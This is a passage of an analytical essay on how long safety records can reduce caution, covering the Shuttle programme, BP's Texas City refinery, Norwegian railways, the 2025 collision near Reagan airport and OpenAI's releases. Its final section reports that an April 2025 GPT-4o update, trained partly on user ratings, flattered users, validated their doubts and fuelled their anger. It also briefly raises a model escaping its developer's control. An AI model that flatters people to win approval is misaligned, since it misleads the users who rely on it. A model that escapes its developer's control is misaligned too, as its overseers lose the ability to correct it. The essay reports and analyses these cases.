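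In March 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early space flights, argued explicitly from the Shuttle's past success. The Kraft report said the Shuttle was about as safe as current technology allowed, and called it "a mature and reliable system" that NASA could therefore manage with much less oversight. It also recommended freezing the design as far as possible, giving most operations to a single company, and reducing the safety and quality organisation "without reducing safety".

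NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected within two months. It said that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that August to defend the practice of having separate government and contractor teams check each other's work. Garcia thought that removing these checks was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. NASA's leaders nevertheless followed the Kraft report's advice, and in 1996 they signed a contract that gave a private company, United Space Alliance, responsibility for many inspections that NASA employees had carried out. (The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fees, so the contract did give it some reason to be careful.)

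The reductions over the following years were large:

| Shuttle program workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

The program's budget also lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. These figures are strong evidence that NASA spent less on the Shuttle, but weaker evidence of how much it cut from safety, because they cover the whole program and most of the people in the table did not work mainly on safety. More direct evidence is that NASA and the White House budget office delayed funding for upgrades, some of which would have made the Shuttle safer.

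The number of flights matters too. NASA flew eight missions in fiscal year 1994 with a workforce of about 27,500, and eight in 1997 with about 19,500, or 29% fewer people. In 2002 it flew only four, so the number of people per flight was back to roughly its 1993 level. This is only partly reassuring, because an ageing vehicle needs more maintenance and much of the work of keeping it ready doesn't depend on how often it flies.

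### How much the record contributed to the cuts

Budget pressure caused most of the cuts before Columbia. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the political case for human space flight, and NASA kept an ambitious set of programs on a flat budget. The International Space Station ran over its budget, and in 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overruns had to come out of NASA's allocation for human space flight, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station. Over the decade, NASA's overall budget lost 13% of its purchasing power and the Shuttle's lost 40%, so the Shuttle cuts also reflect a choice to protect other programs.

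The order of events supports the same conclusion. The Shuttle workforce was about 32,400 in 1991 and had fallen by about 7,100 by the time of the Kraft report, nearly half of the total decline up to 2002. In early 1995 the Shuttle's expected costs over five years were $2.5 billion more than the White House was likely to approve, so NASA needed savings whatever Kraft's committee concluded.

The clean record still seems to have mattered, because it made the savings look safe. If people had not believed the Shuttle was mature, it would have been much harder to argue that NASA could remove layers of checking without losing anything. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA at the time, publicly dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect the Shuttle's safety. In 2001, a senior official told Congress that NASA had reduced the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

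Other experts had already explained why a run of successes proved so little. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that the Shuttle was between 97 and 99% reliable. It calculated that at 98%, there was an even chance of losing another Shuttle within 34 flights. NASA completed 87 missions between the return to flight and Columbia's last. The chance of completing that many without a loss was about 42% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 17% if it was 2 in 100. Counting Columbia, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57, which is much closer to the engineers' old estimate than to the managers'.

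A direct test would need a NASA that faced the same budget in the 1990s but had a worse record. The nearest comparison is the period just after the Challenger accident, when the government funded a recovery that a White House committee estimated at $12 billion, including a replacement Shuttle. But the Cold War was still going on, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the record and the budget. It suggests that the government would have been less willing to make the same cuts soon after an accident.

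By early 2000, internal and external studies had convinced NASA's leaders that the staff cuts had gone too far. The agency stopped the cuts and announced plans to hire several hundred people. An organisation can therefore notice falling safety investment before a disaster, although in this case the correction was late and partial.

The Board blamed Columbia's loss on NASA's organisational culture as much as on the foam that struck the Shuttle. It found that budget cuts had left the safety system without enough resources, people, independence or authority. But it also reported a problem that more money alone would not have solved, which was that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis even when they had the tools to do better.

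### Drift that ends harmlessly

People study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Suppose there were 1,000 organisations running dangerous technology, that standards slipped in 900 of them, and that ten of those 900 had a disaster within a decade. Investigators would find slipping standards in all ten disasters and might conclude that slippage leads to catastrophe, even though 890 of the 900 organisations whose standards slipped had no disaster. If standards had slipped in all 1,000, the slippage wouldn't help to predict which organisations would have one.

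Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They say their cases, which include Challenger, show how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure". They chose disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, whereas organisations that haven't had one rarely release their records. So we also can't tell how often relaxing a standard was sensible. Some standards are stricter than necessary, and experience is one way to find out which.

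The Shuttle's main engines provide a small piece of the missing evidence. Feynman examined them to see whether the problems with the boosters were typical of NASA. NASA seems to have originally approved an engine part only if two samples each ran without failure for twice as long as the part would be used. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, NASA set a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, a point at which inspectors had already seen a crack. It then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only complete breaks.

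This looks much like the history of the O-rings, but all three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman conceded that the new definition might be right and that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem. Engineers also kept working on the cracks, and a new blade shape and surface treatment had apparently stopped them. Standards slipped for both the engines and the boosters, but only a booster failure destroyed the vehicle. Two cases are too few to estimate how often relaxed standards lead to disaster, but they show why someone who studied only the boosters would overestimate the danger.

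Researchers can reduce the problem by studying all the missions in a program. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. This fits the view that leaders' attitudes affect vigilance, but the study doesn't show how often an unrecognised near miss leads to a disaster.

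### Experiments on near misses

Experiments also avoid the problem, because the researchers decide who sees a near miss. In their first study, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck saved the mission. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure. A manager whose mission survives by luck may therefore get the same credit as one who ran it well, and so have little reason to change anything.

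In the second set of studies, students ran a simulated rover and decided each day whether to operate it at the risk of damaging its wheels, with pay that depended on their performance. In one experiment, everyone received data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less deadly than expected, so one possible defence of these people is that they were learning. Dillon and Tinsley considered this and found that participants felt less in danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This complicates the second link in the chain from a clean record to harm, because an organisation could keep the same number in its risk assessment while its staff become more relaxed about it. Checking the written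 estimates might therefore not reveal the change.

The experiments are good evidence that near misses can cause riskier choices, at least for individuals who decide alone with only a modest payment at stake. They don't show how large the effect is in an organisation with reviews, budgets and engineers who object.

The effect also depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than when they saw it as one that did not occur. This held across levels of experience and several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The same event can be described either way, so an organisation may be able to make people more careful by changing how it writes its reports.

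NASA had both kinds of description in 1985. After the nozzle ring failed to seal, Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between the cases, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Earlier that year, Marshall had reduced an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage to a one-page chart for senior officials. The chart listed the damage as an acceptable risk and left out the effect of cold.

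## A refinery and an airport whose good accident figures hid growing hazards

NASA's managers knew about the O-ring damage and persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. Managers can also overlook a danger because the figures they rely on measure a different danger. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was falling in the years before an explosion there in March 2005. US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major passenger crash when a jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

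### Why safety is hard to see

The psychologist James Reason described four paradoxes of safety in *Safety paradoxes and safety culture* (2000). The most relevant here is that people define and measure safety by its absence. They count and investigate accidents because a safe day produces no event to count.

Reason developed the idea in *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of a 2008 book. He places organisations on a line from very vulnerable to very resistant to the hazards of their work. Resistance depends mostly on what managers control, such as maintenance and training. Accidents also depend on luck, so a vulnerable organisation can go years without one and a resistant organisation can still have a disaster. Where accidents are rare, two organisations with equally good records may differ greatly in resistance without knowing it.

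Organisations also move along the line. Managers invest in protection after a serious loss or a frightening near miss, but the improvement is often short-lived because they "forget to be afraid" and move resources back to production. This is close to the full claim that clean records may reduce investment in safety. But Reason presents it as a model, and says that such models don't have to be literally true to be useful.

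Organisational theorist Karl Weick's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) gives one reason why people forget. It describes reliability as a "dynamic non-event", a non-event because nothing goes wrong and dynamic because people keep making small corrections to prevent trouble. If an air traffic controller turns one aircraft early to keep it away from another, both flights are uneventful, just as they would have been if the aircraft had never been near each other. Someone who sees only the results can't tell how much the controller's work contributed, and may conclude that fewer controllers would do.

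A long period without accidents increases the danger only if people let the defences weaken during it. Reason therefore goes too far, as a general rule, in thinking that a wise organisation treats such a period as one of "heightened danger" and strengthens its defences. He accepts that a company can spend so much on protection that it goes bankrupt, so moving some resources back to production is sometimes right.

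René Amalberti, who studied aviation safety, argued in 2001 that the usual method of eliminating errors and breakdowns one by one stops working well once a system has only about one disaster per 10 million events. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, explored his ideas using Norway's railways, which had only two major accidents between 1962 and 2011. They estimated from the long-term trend that Norway could expect about 0.17 fatal train accidents a year by 2011. At that rate, there is a 43% chance of having none in five years. If the risk doubled, the chance would still be 18%, so five years without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that the risk hadn't doubled.

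The railways' good record seems to have made some people less careful. Most Norwegian lines have automatic train control, which brakes a train that approaches a stop signal too fast, and some drivers had come to use it as a normal way of stopping. At the Alnabru freight yard near Oslo, the rules required staff to apply a parking brake to any train left for more than four hours, but staff didn't know the rule existed and had never followed it. The yard had operated for nearly forty years without a serious accident when, in March 2010, an operator released a track brake by mistake and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour.

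But accidents per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% over the fifty years, and the railways greatly expanded incident reporting during the safest decade. Elvik and Voll didn't study spending, but their evidence fits a loss of vigilance in particular places better than a general decline in effort.

### Past harm and the state of the defences

Safety specialists distinguish between two kinds of measure. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, deaths and spills. Leading indicators describe the state of the defences, such as the share of alarms that technicians tested on time or the number of overdue repairs. In its report on Texas City, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) also classes near misses as lagging because a defence has already failed, though they can still give warning before anyone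 is hurt.

A leading indicator is useful only if it tracks the right hazard. Refineries distinguish personal safety (falls, cuts and similar injuries) from process safety (fires, explosions and chemical releases). Most injuries come from ordinary accidents, so handrails and gloves can greatly reduce the injury rate without making a corroded pipe any less likely to burst. A refinery that could expect one explosion every 50 years would have none in about 98% of years, and its injury rate in those years would be almost useless for estimating the explosion risk.

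Leading indicators can mislead too. Norwegian railway staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. The increase could mean that hazards had multiplied, that staff had become better at noticing them, or that staff had become more willing to report them. Elvik and Voll could not determine which, although accidents didn't rise with the reports. Staff can also record work that wasn't done. At Texas City, they ticked off critical start-up steps that nobody had carried out.

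### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit that makes a component of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose stack was open to the air, shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people. BP had placed trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum.

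Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". A BP spokesman later said injury rates at the site had fallen by 70%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

The refinery's process-safety figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Staff completed 95% of their process-safety tasks in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said completion had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme was the injury rate, which determined 10% of the bonus, while cost measures determined half.

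The official US injury rate also leaves out deaths, so three workers' deaths at Texas City in 2004 didn't affect it. The refinery scored well on the measure its leaders watched most closely, even though 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years.

### Where the cuts came from

Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, and both companies had spent less and less on it. The figures below come from BP's internal documents, as the CSB reports them.

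| Spending at the Texas City refinery | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital spending on safety, health, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | −78% |
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| Total maintenance | 2003–2004 | +33% |

Much of the increase in maintenance spending at the end went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Such spending rises when protection is failing, so a maintenance budget is a poor measure of safety investment unless it separates prevention from emergency repairs.

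BP's cuts came from cost targets. In 1999 its chief executive told every business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one BP refinery considered this unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target, partly by spending less on inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the head of Texas City persuaded them to restore less than half of the money. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. But an industry comparison showed it spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, and managers treated the gap as waste to eliminate.

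In its account of these decisions, the CSB does not give improved safety at the refinery as a reason, so the cuts themselves are poor evidence that good metrics reduce safety investment.

### What the injury rate prevented

The injury rate had a clearer effect on what BP decided not to do. The company's leaders had received many warnings. A 2002 study found more than 80 releases of flammable or similar material in two years and raised "serious concerns" about a major accident. In March 2004 a burst pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In January 2005 consultants reported that fear of a catastrophe was exceptionally high among the 1,080 employees they had surveyed. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

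BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but didn't because personal injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that good metrics can keep an organisation from raising its safety investment as danger grows. A panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed BP's five US refineries after the accident and reached a similar conclusion. Izundu quotes its finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel's finding matters because an executive might be more comfortable blaming a misleading statistic than money.

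The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned more broadly that time without a process accident "may contribute to a dangerous and growing sense of complacency". This fits Texas City less well, because the site had recently had a large fire and many of its workers were frightened. The people who felt reassured were mostly senior managers, who received summaries. One summary for BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety in 2004 but left out that year's three major accidents at Texas City.

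The regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), relied on the same kind of figure. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it gave less attention to sites where the main danger was a rare explosion.

Investigators disagreed about how much the cuts contributed to the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal reports that BP said its own inquiry had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. The CSB examined earlier events and makes the better case. It found that the refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and that managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter and two other important pieces of equipment were faulty. In 2002 engineers had also proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have safely burned off escaping vapour, but managers chose a cheaper option.

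Money was only one cause. The open stack was a 1950s design that Amoco kept when it replaced the equipment in 1997. Operators had also grown used to overfilling the tower. In the previous five years, they had filled it beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups without a disaster. This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, except that nobody at Texas City reported or analysed the overfilling.

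BP later promised to spend an average of $1.7 billion a year improving its US refineries between 2007 and 2010, up from $1.2 billion in 2005, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*. In 2010 the industry published a standard set of process-safety indicators. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that OSHA still has not met a CSB recommendation to make companies review the safety effects of budget cuts and staff changes before making them, as they already must for many technical changes.

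Five years after Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work, and visiting executives were on board partly to celebrate this. Elvik and Voll cite the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who found that people had dispensed with some of the well's safety barriers and misinterpreted information about the well. A count of such injuries couldn't have revealed either problem.

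Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe a wider pattern in which industries whose injury figures have stopped improving sometimes have unexpected large fatal accidents. Such cases show that a disaster can happen despite a low injury rate, but showing that a low rate makes one more likely would require a comparison with similar companies that had higher rates.

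### Why prevention earns no credit

The consultants at Texas City found that managers had a personal reason to put off maintenance. Injuries and budgets counted for or against them immediately, while neglected equipment might fail "later, on someone else's watch".

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman analysed this problem in a 2001 article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. In their model, people divide their time between producing things now and maintaining or improving the system that produces them. If they spend less time on maintenance, output rises immediately because the equipment stays in reasonable condition for a while. Breakdowns then become more common and output falls. Managers respond by asking for more production, which leaves even less time for maintenance. The early gain makes the mistake hard to notice because the neglected work seems to have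 been unnecessary.

An invented example shows how long the delay can be. Suppose a plant develops 100 new faults a year and spends $10 million repairing 100, at $100,000 each. It has a constant backlog of 50 faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. A new manager then cuts the repair budget by a quarter, so the backlog grows by 25 faults a year.

| Years after the cut | Faults waiting at year's end | Chance of a serious accident in a year with that many faults | Total saved |
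|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4.9% | $0 |
| 1 | 75 | 7.2% | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 100 | 9.5% | $5 million |
| 3 | 125 | 11.8% | $7.5 million |
| 4 | 150 | 13.9% | $10 million |

The annual risk has nearly tripled by the fourth year, but the manager still has about a 64% chance of getting through all four years without a serious accident, compared with 82% if the budget had stayed the same. The most likely result is therefore a clean record and $10 million in savings, which may well earn the manager a promotion. If the next manager restores the old budget, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink, and the risk stays at 13.9% a year. Clearing the extra faults would cost the second manager $10 million, exactly what the first manager saved, and the benefit would be hard to see because it would consist of accidents that didn't happen.

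Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson described a related loop in a 2006 paper on common patterns in accidents. A safety programme reduces accidents, which makes the programme look unnecessary. When money is tight, managers weaken training and oversight. The risk rises, but nobody notices for some time because accidents remain rare.

The two loops call for different remedies. In Marais and her colleagues' loop, people come to believe that the danger has fallen, so better measures of the danger might stop the decline. Repenning and Sterman's loop doesn't require that belief, because a manager who knows exactly how many faults are waiting may still leave them for a successor. The second loop fits the cuts at Texas City better, since the warnings were explicit and the targets were based on cost, but the first better describes the executives who decided not to intervene. Neither paper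 measures how often such loops lead to disaster.

### What kept airlines investing in safety

US airlines are the best-known exception. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people, no US airline had a major passenger crash until January 2025. Under the simplest version of the safety paradox, airlines and their regulator would have relaxed long before then.

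Mandatory standards were one thing that prevented this. After the Buffalo crash, Congress required most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, so airlines had to pay for that experience however safe they felt. Regional airlines complained that the rule made pilots scarce and expensive, and experts still disagree about how much it improves safety. But Congress kept it when it renewed aviation law in 2024, after 15 years without a comparable crash.

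Independent investigators also keep attention on hazards when accidents are rare. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The NTSB investigates crashes and some serious incidents, and publishes its findings, including criticism of the FAA, but it can only recommend changes.

Airlines and the FAA also learn about mistakes that harmed nobody, because the people who report them have some protection. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. At Texas City, by contrast, staff weren't reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", according to the refinery's own business plan.

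What these arrangements have in common is that they don't rely on managers staying worried. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because aircraft, engines and warning systems also improved over the same decades. Similar technology is clearly not enough by itself. Reason (1997) notes that airlines around the world fly much the same aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best. (Fatal accidents are so rare that chance probably explains part of this 42-fold difference.)

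In a 2016 paper, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines learn from near misses, judging by whether they later had fewer accidents. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This matches the near-miss experiments, in which people's response depended on whether they saw an event as a disaster that almost happened. It also suggests a weakness in airline safety, since a hazard can produce thousands of events that all look routine.

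### The collision near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The NTSB then examined records of earlier flights near the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

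Most of the 15,214 events weren't alarming. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from airliners they could see, and an aircraft almost a mile away may pose no danger. But each uneventful encounter seemed to confirm that the arrangement worked, which made it easy to accept.

The record was much weaker evidence of safety than the number of encounters implies. By the rule of three, 39 months without a collision rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one collision every 13 months. Reagan airport had gone much longer without such a collision, which would lower that limit if traffic and procedures had stayed the same. Even so, an acceptable rate for airliners would be far lower than a few years of safe encounters could demonstrate. The 85 closest encounters were more informative because they showed how often little margin remained.

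The layout of the routes also showed this danger. A helicopter flying at its maximum permitted height near the river's east bank could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to one of the runways, so a small error by either pilot could close that gap.

In its 2026 final report, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. It also found that the FAA had neither regularly reviewed its helicopter routes and the available data nor acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Air traffic control had relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, partly because this kept traffic moving.

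That last point makes it hard to attribute the failure to airlines' good record. The FAA had a practical reason to keep the arrangement whether or not the record reassured it, and the NTSB's findings don't show that the agency cut safety spending at the airport because crashes were rare. The findings show that collecting warnings isn't enough if nobody has to respond to them. California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over incidents that hurt nobody, but the helicopter route near Reagan airport had no threshold of close encounters that would automatically trigger a review.

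In March 2025 the NTSB published its count and urged the FAA to keep helicopters off that part of the route when airliners were using that runway. The FAA closed that part of the route the same month. Every event in the count had happened before the collision, so the FAA could have made the same decision in 2024.

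## OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4o: how uneventful launches changed caution

When OpenAI finished GPT-2 in early 2019, it had no long record of earlier deployments to consult. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. The company therefore released only a much smaller version of the model. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

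### GPT-2's release in four steps

OpenAI published larger versions over the next nine months. (A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
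| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and malicious use of this version could change the plan to release the largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI looked for misuse by watching websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by talking to security experts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI found some people discussing misuse, but that they seemed to know little about machine learning. There was less of this discussion by May.

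This kind of search is much better at finding amateurs than professionals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other skilled groups are hard to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Misuse would also have been hard to count. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time in a test where GPT-2 had written half the texts. If GPT-2 had written one in every 1,000 posts on a website and the detector were just as accurate there, fewer than 2% of the posts it flagged would have come from GPT-2. The clean record was therefore reasonable evidence that amateurs weren't doing much harm, but weak evidence about anyone more capable.

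The lack of observed misuse was only one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full version of GPT-2. In a survey, people gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available, so OpenAI thought releasing it added little risk. Others could also build similar models, so withholding this one achieved less each month. However, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause.

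### Excessive caution or cheap insurance

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

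By March 2025 OpenAI had moved closer to its critics' view of the GPT-2 release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the company's handling of GPT-2 an example of "outsized caution". It attributes this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, rejected this account. He said that no part of the decision depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for releasing the model in steps.

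Brundage has the better argument about 2019, because the absence of harm is poor evidence that the staged release of GPT-2 was a waste. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing the whole model at once had a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, that a staged release would have prevented half of that harm, and that the delay cost $1 million. The staged release would then have prevented an average of $2.5 million of harm at a cost of $1 million. But 19 times out of 20 there would have been no harm to prevent, and the delay would have looked like a waste.

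The insurance argument only works when the precaution is a small burden, though. Jack Clark worked on the GPT-2 release and later joined Anthropic. In a retrospective essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, he says he thinks well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true eventually, but that forecasters are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. That is a reason to be wary of burdensome precautions against a harm that may be years away. Delaying the largest version of GPT-2 by nine months was a fairly small burden. The delay also couldn't have done much more than postpone any harm, since by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20.

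The disagreement matters because a company's account of its past affects who bears the burden of proof in later decisions. In public comments quoted by Nolan, Brundage said OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. NASA's managers put a similar burden on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch.

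It is less clear that uneventful releases changed OpenAI's mind. OpenAI attributes the change to a new theory of how AI progresses. Six years without an obvious disaster may have made that theory more attractive, but this is an inference. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Disinformation was one of the main harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, so this decision is consistent with a clean record reducing caution, but the timing alone doesn't establish the motive.

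### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI calls its current approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, studies how people use it, improves the safeguards and applies the lessons to the next system. Unlike staged deployment, which gradually widens access to one system, iterative deployment spans a series of systems.

OpenAI argues that AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that real use reveals problems that laboratories miss, and that gradual improvement gives society time to adapt. An earlier OpenAI post, written after about two years of selling access to its models, supports the claim about real use by reporting that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most.

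Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a good example in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some said they relied on them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Laboratory tests of the model alone would probably not have revealed this. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, then tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave disturbing guidance.

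Most objections to iterative deployment concern what happens when the next model is very different from the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description. Bishop and colleagues' method for driverless cars has the same weakness, since it assumes that the system stays the same.

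The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but expects "phase changes", in which a new model makes old precautions ineffective. If developers wait for visible harm before they respond to rapidly growing capabilities, they will respond too late. Risk can rise even while the safety record stays clean. Suppose a laboratory plans to release 20 models, each more capable than the last, and knows that one of them will be the first to have some dangerous ability, but not which one. The chance that it is the first model is 1 in 20. After ten harmless releases, the chance that it is the eleventh has doubled to 1 in 10, because it must be one of the ten models left.

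Real laboratories don't know that such a threshold exists, and a harmless release is some evidence that it doesn't. They can also test for dangerous abilities before release, which gives better evidence than a weaker model's record. But the example shows that the argument for iterative deployment depends on failures starting small. Spam and bad medical advice would probably cause many minor harms before a major one, so the argument works well for them. It is weak for a model that helps one skilled group carry out a single large attack, or that escapes its developer's control, because the first failure could be severe and irreversible. thezvi concludes that iterative deployment is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop.

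OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Its statement says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it may limit some future systems to trusted users or secure settings. Acting on a vague warning when the metrics look good is harder, and the following month OpenAI had to decide whether to do it.

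### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI regularly adjusted the model's personality and helpfulness. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

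The sycophancy came from training, in which OpenAI's models produce answers, receive scores for them, and learn to give answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through several checks:

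- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before users see it, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.
- Expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for its behaviour, gave a less favourable verdict. Some said it "felt" slightly off.

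Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

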